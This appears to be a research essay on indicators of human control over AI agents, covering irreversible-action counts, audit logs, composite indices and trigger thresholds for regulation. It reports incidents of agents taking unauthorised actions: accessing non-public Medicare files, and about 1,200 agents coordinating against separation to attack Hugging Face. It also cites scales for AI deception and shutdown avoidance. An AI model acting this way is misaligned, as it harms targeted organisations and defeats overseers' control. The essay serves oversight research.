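The percentage of AI agents' actions that are irreversible can fall while the number of such actions rises. Suppose agents make 1 million tool calls a month and 0.8% are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for its customers. If a year later the share has halved to 0.4% but agents make 10 million calls a month, irreversible calls have risen from 8,000 to 40,000 a month.

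| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls a month | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 times |
| Irreversible share | 0.8% | 0.4% | half |
| Irreversible calls a month | 8,000 | 40,000 | 5 times |
| Hours to check each one for 30 seconds | 67 | 333 | 5 times |

Suppose a company's AI agents go from taking 1 million actions, 0.8% of them irreversible, to taking 10 million, 0.4% of them irreversible. The company could truthfully report that each action was half as likely to be irreversible, although the number of irreversible actions had risen from 8,000 to 40,000. To keep the number at 8,000, the irreversible share would have had to fall to 0.08%.

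The percentage of calls that are irreversible is better for judging whether a typical call has become safer, while the count is better for judging how much could go wrong and how many people the company needs to check the calls. The count doesn't measure harm, because the agents may have become better at choosing when to act. If the number of irreversible calls rose fivefold but the error rate on them fell to a fifth, the number of irreversible mistakes would stay the same.

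### Authority that remains on paper

Institutions' records of who has formal authority may not change when influence does. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and politicians to keep passing laws, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret them. Software that sets the agenda can also gain influence without anyone's title changing.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws two historical comparisons in an 80,000 Hours interview. Kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads, and English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. The aristocrats are the better example of a decline that could go unnoticed, because industry overtook them over generations while most of them kept their titles and estates. The English monarchy's greatest defeats were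 obvious, since Parliament tried and executed Charles I in 1649 and James II fled the country in 1688.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators that don't rely on formal titles. They propose reporting AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, measuring how much widely consumed content is created mainly by people, and tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Legislative complexity is the weakest of these indicators, because laws can become more complex for many reasons unrelated to AI.

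*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural change caused by AI conceals itself, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Someone whose tastes have shifted may notice wanting different things but doesn't see this as a loss. This is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, but researchers can still look for shifts by comparing groups that use AI heavily with groups that don't, or by comparing people's views with what they wrote ten years earlier. It is much harder to decide whether a shift is a loss of influence or an ordinary change of mind.

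### Two delays in 2026

The companies that run AI agents hold most records of what the agents do, so outsiders often depend on a company to look for a problem and then report it. Two incidents at OpenAI show how long this can take.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, and the company emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's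 Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the incident to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff reading it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |

The government received its first notice 83 days after the incident, and OpenAI had known about it for about a third of that time. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". Better detection would have shortened only the time before OpenAI knew.

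The other incident came to light much faster. Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

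One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, whereas no outsider seems to have noticed the access to the Medicare site. A week also understates the detection delay. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI staff first detected some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May, about two months before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not know what it meant.

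The two incidents show that a company can hold the relevant records for weeks without knowing what is in them. They aren't evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun, or of how fast it would go, because both were sudden, unauthorised acts by agents inside one company, whereas gradual disempowerment would consist mostly of handovers that people agree to. Two cases are also too few to establish a typical delay before discovery, and they are probably unrepresentative, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered.

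It isn't clear whether a slow change would take longer to detect than a single incident. Finding one bad run among billions is hard, while random samples of a few thousand decisions are enough to reveal a steady trend. But a slow change produces no complaints and breaks no rules, so nobody may think to take the samples. This suggests that regular measurement would matter more for slow change than for incidents, which people sometimes notice without it.

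### Losing the ability to take decisions back

Skills can disappear before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues call one cause anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to automate a task, firms train fewer people to do it and students choose other careers. Suppose an accounting firm stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work in a few years. The AI share of its audits is 10% both this year and next, but the firm will have fewer experienced auditors in a decade. An indicator based on actions would change only after the skills were lost. Mitchell and colleagues warn that staff who stay may also get out of practice.

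People who have little influence today may still be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the chance of restoring it as a separate question. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A firm that lets AI run its warehouse has given up little if it could put people back in charge within a week. It may be in a better position than a firm that still makes most decisions itself but relies on three experts who are all about to retire.

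Boudreaux said in RAND's interview that people might be unable to reverse a loss of control because the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many connected organisations would be costly and complicated. The assessment that he and Moon recommend, of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, therefore covers expertise, institutional knowledge and the procedures people need to decide together. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would estimate how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

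Moon and Boudreaux don't prescribe a test, but a simple one could measure how much of the work people could do without AI:

unaided capacity = decisions that staff could make per day without AI ÷ decisions needed per day

Suppose an insurer settles 1,000 claims a day, and AI settles 900 of them. The ten remaining claims handlers could each settle 40 a day if they did nothing else, so the insurer's unaided capacity is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. It would need 15 more handlers to do without AI. If the staff can train five people at a time and each group takes six months, training all 15 takes a year and a half. If five of the ten handlers then retire, unaided capacity falls to 20%, while AI still settles 90% of claims.

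The figure of 40 claims a day should come from a trial. The insurer could switch off the AI system for a day, or give staff past claims to settle without it, and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results. The trial should include unusual claims, since staff who can handle routine ones may be unable to judge a disputed fire claim. If managers announce the date, staff can prepare and will perform better than they would in a real emergency.

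These trials cost money, and some skills, such as running a telephone exchange by hand, are not worth keeping. The trials make most sense where a failure would be hard to repair and training takes years, as in medicine, courts or the control of a power grid.

A trial in which one organisation switches off its AI systems for a day can overstate how well it would manage without them. An insurer's staff might cope on their own while the hospitals and banks they deal with carry on as usual. But if those organisations also rely on AI and expect answers within seconds, going back to people would delay everyone's work, and the insurer could not fix that alone. Testing for this would require several organisations to switch off their AI systems on the same day.

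## How indicators could be collected, combined and published

Indicators of AI control, including how well staff can work without AI, depend on records that someone must keep, label, add up and release. Few people outside the companies involved have these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that AI agents now act together on the web and that humans know little about what they do.

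### Who holds the records

Suppose an insurer's AI agent pays a customer a $400 refund. The company that runs the model logs a call to a payment tool, the insurer's accounts show a refund on a claim, and the bank records a transfer. Each record lacks some of the information needed to calculate an action share.

| Holder | What the records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Tool calls and the requests behind them | Whether the action took effect, and what people did |
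| Tool registries | Tools that developers publish and install | Whether anyone used them |
| Payment networks | Amount, accounts and time of every payment | Whether an agent started it |
| Employers | Finished work by staff and by agents | Work at other firms |
| Public bodies | Their own decisions and whatever firms must report to them | Most private activity |

Employers' records are the best starting point because they cover actions by both people and AI agents, but there are millions of employers and they keep records in different forms. There are fewer payment networks, and they already share a format. In Stein's comparison of monitoring methods, providers' usage data have the widest coverage but probably miss the highest-stakes uses. Surveys of regulated firms can cover those uses, but only months or years later. An indicator would therefore have to combine sources, and the organizations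 holding the records would need a shared reference number for each action to avoid counting the same one, such as a refund, more than once.

### Attributing an action to an AI or a person

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often work through a person's account, so logs show their actions as the person's own. If a clerk settles 600 refunds and her agent settles 400 under her login, the insurer's records show 1,000 human refunds, and the action share comes out as zero instead of 40%. The paper proposes a credential that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it, so that every log entry can include both.

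Attribution is harder when agents pass work to other agents. The clerk might ask one agent to clear a backlog, and that agent might give part of the job to a second, which calls the payment tool. Even if each agent identifies itself correctly, the final log may not show that a person asked for anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap. In a survey it cites, by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and Strata (a company that sells identity software), only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The paper's inference that accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments is too strong even if the survey is representative, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten systems also falls outside the 28%.

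*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would record for every action who requested it, which agents planned it and carried it out, which tool they used, and under whose authority and within which limits they acted. AI actions include both decisions that a person delegated and decisions that agents made without being asked. If a coordinating agent recorded only that "the agent decided X", nobody could later tell which kind of decision it was.

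Attributing actions across organisations is even harder. Hugging Face could record and stop the attack on its systems in July 2026, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). The connection became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on agent IDs, which agents would show to the services they use. People who run agents for fraud would omit the IDs, so a count based on IDs would be a minimum.

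### Classifying and correcting

With millions of actions to sort by field and consequence, most producers will use a language model. Its errors matter less if people check a random sample, because the sample shows how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model recognises 80% of consequential actions and wrongly marks 5% of trivial ones as consequential. If it marks 12.5% of all actions, the true share is:

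(0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%

The correction works only if the people who check the sample agree on the labels. Stein measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. It was 0.7 for sorting tools into perception, reasoning and action, but 0.32 for sorting servers into fields of work. An indicator of how often agents act is therefore easier to defend than one that breaks their actions down by field.

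### Aggregating without exposing customers

Providers can't publish individual actions, since the records contain medical notes, bank details and business plans. For conversations, Anthropic uses Clio, a system in which language models summarise each conversation without private details and group similar ones. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, notes that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to such detailed text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from summaries like these.

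Counts are easier to protect than text. To provide differential privacy, the best-known formal guarantee, the provider adds random noise to a published number, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one customer's data were missing. The noise has to hide the largest contribution one customer could make, so the provider caps each contribution. With a cap of 100 irreversible actions per customer and a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise has a standard deviation of about 141. That is less than 2% of a count of 8,000 but almost three times a count of 50.

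The cap also distorts the total, because a customer whose agents took 50,000 irreversible actions would count for only 100. Rare uses and very heavy users matter a great deal for human control, so it is better for providers to report exact figures on them in confidence to a public body, which can then decide what to release.

### Existing publications

AI companies publish the most regular data. Anthropic (2026) released *Economic primitives*, a report in its Anthropic Economic Index series, in January, followed by further reports in March and June. The series covers Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API but, according to PPC Land, not use through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. If a bank moved its agents from Anthropic's API to Amazon's, the index would show a fall in use even though the agents did the same work.

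Changes in the method or timing of data collection can also look like changes in use. The sample for Anthropic's March report ran from 5 to 12 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, so some of the difference from the previous sample, taken in November, may reflect people trying out the new model. By the June report, Anthropic had replaced these seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling. This is a better method, but its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Publishers should keep every earlier edition available, so that outsiders can tell revisions from real changes in use.

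OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated on 26 October, is based on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI publishes data on organisations separately, and those data include agentic work. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state. The volunteer who runs it can pick indicators that a company might avoid, but has to rely on data that others release.

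Some governments, including those of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, publish registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. A typical entry describes a system's purpose and names the organisation responsible for it. A program that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks gets one entry whether it ranks 500 claims a year or 5 million. The British template has a field for the frequency and scale of use, but officials answer it in their own words, so nobody can add up the answers.

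| Source | Coverage | Frequency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | Three reports from January to June 2026 | Company data, rated by the company's own model |
| OpenAI Signals | Individual ChatGPT accounts, with separate data on organisations | Regular updates | Company data |
| AI Security Institute's tool study | Public agent tools, November 2024 to February 2026 | One study with monthly figures | Government body, using Claude to classify |
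| *Tracking AI Influence* | Metrics from other sources | No stated schedule | Volunteer |
| Government registers | Systems in public bodies | Whenever a body files an entry | Governments describing their own systems |

None of the five sources compares the number of consequential actions by AI systems with the number by people.

### An index of power

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose combining many indicators into a measure of who has power over whom as AI spreads. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they treat power as a relation in which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

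The index would describe each pair of groups, A and B, by several dimensions. A's bases are its resources, such as money or data, and its means are the ways it uses them. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and the degree is how much A changes the probability of each. The index also includes the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying. For example, a government can pass a law (means) that requires AI companies to publish safety tests (scope). If the law raises the probability that a company publishes them from 20% to 90%, the degree is 70 percentage points.

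Kim and colleagues propose a framework but present no data. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and read a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Anonymity is especially useful here because some experts would have power over others.

The index would not measure AI control as it stands, because its definition covers only relations among human actors. It treats an AI system as a resource of whoever owns it, so it would show an agent taking over a ministry's decisions only if this shifted power between human groups. However, the idea of measuring control by degree applies well to AI. Anthropic's experiment with 50 analysts measured an AI agent's degree of control, and found that the agent's preference shifted the probability of an analyst's choice by 72 percentage points.

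### How to calculate a composite index

Kim and colleagues intend to follow a ten-step handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Much of the arithmetic is in three operations: normalising, weighting and combining. Normalising puts every component on the same scale, usually from 0 to 1:

normalised value = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For example, an office's agents might work 30 times as fast as its staff, take 40% of all actions and have an effective number of domains of 3.67 out of 12. The scale component is then 0.40, and scope is (3.67 − 1) ÷ (12 − 1) = 0.24. If the speed ratio can run from 1 to 100, speed is (30 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) = 0.29, and the average of the three is 0.31. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same, speed is log 30 ÷ log 100 = 0.74 and the average is 0.46, so this choice alone raises the index by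 0.15. The logarithmic scale seems more sensible, since a rise from 1 to 10 probably matters more than one from 91 to 100.

The minimum and maximum need to stay fixed as well. If another office reached a speed ratio of 1,000 and the publisher raised the maximum to match, the first office's index would fall from 0.46 to 0.38 even though its work had not changed.

Weighting sets how much each component counts, which is separate from how much each action counts. Suppose one office scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for both scale and scope, while another scores 0.5 for all three. With equal weights, both average 0.5. If speed counts double, the first office rises to 0.60, and if speed counts half, it falls to 0.42. The second office stays at 0.50, so the weights determine which office ranks higher.

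The method of combining matters too. The arithmetic mean allows a high score in one component to make up for low scores elsewhere. The geometric mean, which for three components is the cube root of their product, allows less of this:

| Components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1 − geometric mean of the human side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

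The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, uses a geometric mean so that high income cannot fully make up for poor health. In an index of AI control, high values are the worrying ones, so a geometric mean would make the uneven office look safer. One fix is to subtract each component from 1, take the geometric mean, and subtract the result from 1. The uneven office then has human-side values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, with a geometric mean of 0.37, which gives it an AI index of 0.63.

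### One number or several

Kim and colleagues argue that a single number attracts attention and makes it easier to compare places and years. They cite the Human Development Index, which broadened economic policy beyond income, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which US competition authorities use to judge market concentration. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index is a weaker precedent than it seems for a composite of speed, scale and scope. It sums squared market shares, which are all in the same unit, while the composite requires deciding how many points of speed equal a point of scope.

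Kim and colleagues warn that different dimensions of power may not be comparable. They plan to publish a profile of each group, a set of numbers for each pair, and a written report.

A panel of separate figures suits AI action better than a weighted average, mainly because the components call for different responses. If agents have become too fast for people to stop them, a firm can delay the effects of their actions. If agents have spread into too many fields, it can withdraw permissions. An average would hide which response is needed. Journalists will still want one number, and the publisher could give them a measured quantity that readers can understand without knowing any weights, such as the share of irreversible actions that no person approved.

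### Gaming, secrecy and self-grading

Once an indicator has consequences for firms, they will have reasons to influence it. Suppose an insurer's agents settle 900 refunds and its staff settle 100, so the action share is 90%. If the staff start to log each refund as ten approvals, the share falls to 900 ÷ 1,900, or 47%. The remedy is to count an outcome that an outsider also records, here the payment to the customer.

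A firm could also have an agent split one $10,000 payment into fifty payments of $200 to keep each below the threshold for a consequential action. US rules already counter this trick by requiring banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day when deciding whether to report them. Relabelling an agent as "workflow software" is harder to detect. Auditors would have to test a sample of products, and the definition of an agent should depend on what the software does, not its name.

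Nominal human sign-off may be the most tempting way to game an indicator, because it takes little effort and keeps the official figures high. Kulveit and colleagues observe that organisations will have incentives to delegate to AI whatever the rules are. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls the problem "Human Oversight Nominalism" and recommends that every AI system have a named human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. But a named owner may still lack the time to review each decision. Someone who signs off 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Firms should therefore report approvals per reviewer per hour and how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

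Commercial secrecy is a more reasonable obstacle, since the number of actions reveals how much business a provider has. National statistics offices handle this by collecting figures in confidence and publishing only totals. When there are only a few large providers, totals can still reveal too much. If three companies handle 50, 30 and 20 billion tool calls, the second can subtract its 30 billion from the published 100 billion and learn that its rivals handle 70 billion between them. Publishing growth since a base year instead of the total would reduce this risk and still show the trend.

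Insurers might also get companies to count the actions their AI agents take. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. An insurer that does cover such claims has good reason to ask for the count, because the risk depends on how many actions the agents take.

Most of the existing data is self-graded. Anthropic, for example, produces the measures in its Economic Index by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, much as it did for its R&D Automation Index. An outside body could have people and another company's model re-rate a random sample, and publish how often the ratings differ.

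That check depends on complete, unaltered records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that the party whose behaviour an audit log documents usually writes, stores and displays the log. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. The company could recalculate all the codes to hide a change, but if it sends the latest code to an outsider every day, the outsider could detect the mismatch. Even then, the codes can't reveal an action that the company never logged.

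### Laws that could supply the data

The EU's AI Act would produce the most useful data. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The rules do not require anyone to publish a count of actions. An amendment has delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

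California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. It also requires them to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires developers to report how many actions their agents take, so these reports alone could not be used to calculate the number of incidents per action.

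An older Illinois law on video interviews comes closer to counting decisions, although its purpose is to detect racial bias. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of the videos to choose whom to interview in person must report each year the race and ethnicity of applicants who did and did not get an interview. If employers report numbers rather than percentages, adding up the groups gives the number of people the software turned down. But because the law applies only to employers that rely "solely" on AI, an employer may be able to avoid reporting by having a manager glance at the list.

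The EU's trade reports are still the best model, because a regulator can count both people and algorithms in them. For AI agents, a smaller first step would be for developers to include, in the risk summaries they already send to California, how many irreversible actions their internal agents took and how many of those a person approved beforehand.

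## How indicators could trigger intervention

A published count of what AI agents do, such as the number of irreversible actions that nobody approved, protects people only if someone has to act on it. A trigger threshold is a published indicator value that requires a stated response. US stock exchanges have had such thresholds since 1988 and stop trading when prices fall far enough. Nobody appears to have adopted a similar rule based on what AI agents do, although researchers have proposed several thresholds for AI.

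### The parts of a trigger rule

A trigger rule needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to confirm the reading, a response, a deadline and a condition for ending the response. The table lists these parts for the trading halts described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (the SEC regulates US stock markets) and for a hypothetical rule on insurers' AI agents.

| Part | US market-wide trading halt | Invented rule for insurers |
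|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Share of payments that agents make without a person's approval |
| Value | 7%, 13% or 20% | 5% |
| Who confirms it | The exchanges, from a public index | An outside auditor, from bank records |
| Response | All trading stops | Firms restore human approval for payments above $1,000 |
| Deadline | At once | 18 months |
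| Release | After 15 minutes, or the next day if the fall reaches 20% | The auditor finds that staff can stop a wrong payment in time |

The condition for releasing the insurers has to test whether they have fixed the original problem. If the rule released them whenever their share dropped back below 5%, it would stop applying once people started approving payments again, and the share would climb back.

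### Automatic responses and reviews

Some thresholds trigger a fixed response, while others only require someone to investigate. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites that hold hazardous substances, uses the first kind. A site's duties depend on the quantity it stores, regardless of the operator's record, according to *What Should Governments Do?*, Simon Fraser University's companion website to a book on AI regulation. The website proposes the same approach for AI, under which oversight would become mandatory once a system crossed set values for its capability, autonomy, scale of use and access to outside systems.

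Automatic rules are fast and leave companies little room to argue that their case is special, but they also act on false readings. Suppose a regulator monitors 200 firms, ten of which are over a limit. Its indicator flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190, which is nine or ten firms. If the rule makes every flagged firm restrict its agents, about half of the restricted firms would be under the limit.

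Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, lean towards open-ended standards that leave regulators room to decide, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. They also warn that regulators tend to put off decisions until they have enough evidence, by which time intervention may cost more or no longer work.

A reasonable compromise is to make the less disruptive response automatic and leave the more disruptive one to a review. A firm that crosses the threshold could immediately lose the right to give its agents new permissions, while the regulator takes up to three months to decide whether to withdraw existing ones. If the regulator misses its deadline, the freeze on new permissions should stay in place so that the firm gains nothing from delay.

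### How early a threshold must sit

Lead time is the time between an indicator crossing a threshold and the response taking effect. If the indicator keeps growing during that time, the threshold has to sit well below the level that people want to avoid:

threshold = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a regulator wants to keep AI systems from taking more than 40% of some kind of action. If the AI share doubles every six months and a response takes 18 months, the share doubles three times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be 40% ÷ 8 = 5%. If the figures also come out six months late, the share doubles once more before the regulator sees that it has crossed the trigger, so the trigger must be 2.5%.

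The share of actions taken by AI can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds, which are the number of AI actions divided by the number of human actions, can. If agents' actions double every six months while people's stay the same, the odds also double every six months, and the share levels off as it approaches 100%. At a 40% share, the odds are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.667. Three doublings (18 months) earlier, the odds would have been 0.667 ÷ 8 = 0.083, which is a share of 0.083 ÷ 1.083 = 7.7%. Four doublings (24 months) earlier, the share would have been 4.0%.

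| Months before the 40% limit | If the share doubles every six months | If the odds double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 18 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 20% | 25% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |

The trigger can be higher when the odds double, rather than the share itself, because the share then rises by 15 points instead of 20 in the six months before it reaches 40%.

Wrongly assuming that the odds will double is more dangerous than wrongly assuming that the share will. If the trigger is 7.7% and the share doubles every six months, the share would be about 62% when the response took effect. If the trigger is 5% and the odds double every six months, it would be only 30%. The lower trigger is safer, unless responding early has serious drawbacks.

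Uncertainty about the growth rate matters even more. With a total delay of 24 months, a response that must take effect by the time the share reaches 40% has to be triggered at 0.6% if the share doubles every four months, or at 10% if it doubles every twelve. A regulator who assumes a doubling time of six months would set the trigger at 2.5%. If the share actually doubles every four months, it will reach 40% after 16 months, eight months before the response takes effect.

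Growth can be much faster than any of these rates. In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of work that Claude led doubled at least every five and a half weeks between February and August 2026. At that pace, a response that takes 18 months would have to be triggered when the share was about 0.002%. The index may exaggerate how much the work changed, but even a much slower rise would leave too little time to respond.

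It is also hard to tell whether a very low trigger has been reached. If an auditor checks 1,000 decisions and the true AI share is 2.5%, the measured share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.5%. Waiting for a second quarterly reading would prevent some false alarms, but would add three months to the delay and lower the necessary trigger to 1.8%.

Responding faster is often more practical than setting an earlier trigger. If regulators had drafted and tested their orders beforehand and needed only three months to respond, the trigger could be 14%, even with figures published six months late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions another way to gain time, postponing a deployment until an adequate response is ready.

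### What the proposals for AI track

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose a scale of warning levels partly modelled on terrorism alerts and pandemic phases. The scale is based on seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of them. Level 1 covers cases seen only in research or tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale.

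This scale tracks incidents and observed behaviour, so its level can rise simply because people use AI more. If the number of agents grows tenfold and they fail at the same rate, two incidents become twenty. Words such as "multiple" and "widespread" are also open to dispute, and the scale doesn't specify a response for any level.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard the levels can be to apply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, which suggests Level 1. But they broke into a real company's systems, and Level 4 includes systems that can operate outside their intended limits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but acknowledge that such systems may already be in wide use by Level 4.

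Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the groups able to settle a decision, in fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. This indicator tracks who has authority, not actions, incidents or capability. They leave each field to set its own minimum. For example, if a committee of five decides by majority, requiring at least two people in every winning trio would allow only one AI member. Such a minimum gives no early warning, since a single appointment can breach it. The lack of warning matters less here than it would for an indicator that tracks a growing share, because someone has to approve each appointment and can refuse.

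In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He reasons that developers can rule out actions that are dangerous on their own, but can't foresee what thousands of harmless-looking actions might add up to. In the simplest version, agents may take 100 actions in a row once experience shows that all sequences of 99 carry very low risk. Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the limit and how they count actions toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

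Osogami's proposal is the closest of the main proposals to an action count, but it limits each agent's run, not AI's share of activity. Moving from 100 actions to 10,000 one action at a time would take 9,900 rounds of evidence. Osogami wants the expansion to be slow, but a regulator would surely allow larger steps, and each larger step weakens the argument from experience. A large group of agents could also easily exceed the limit. If each of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had been limited to 50 actions, they could still have taken 60,000 in total. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

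*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes two thresholds for AI that develops AI, both discussed at a workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. For example, a company has crossed it if output would fall from 100 to 40 without the agents but only to 55 without half the staff. The second concerns agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

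The first threshold tracks how much a company relies on AI capability, and the second tracks the capability itself. Both are hard to observe, since no company will lay off half its researchers to measure them. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code agents write, how long the tasks they can do are, and how helpful staff find them. The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". It also estimates that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. If an indicator doubles every six months, companies would therefore need a warning at least four doublings ahead.

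| Proposal | What it tracks | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, warning levels | Incidents and observed behaviour | Described in words | None attached to the levels |
| Moon and Boudreaux, minimum participation | Who can settle a decision | Left to each field | Keep enough people in the deciding groups |
| Osogami, limit on autonomous operation | Actions in a row | A number for each type of agent | The agent stops or consults a person |
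| Clymer and colleagues, automated AI development | Capability and reliance on AI | Two definitions | Safeguards ready beforehand, not binding |

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a five-second trading pause helped stop a fall in prices that automated trading had accelerated. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the US futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

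Traders were already worried about European debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The fund used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price into account.

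High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. But volume was a poor measure of demand. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts to each other. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level.

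At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some sellers held back, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in that explanation, and we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but members feared that five seconds might be too short after major news.

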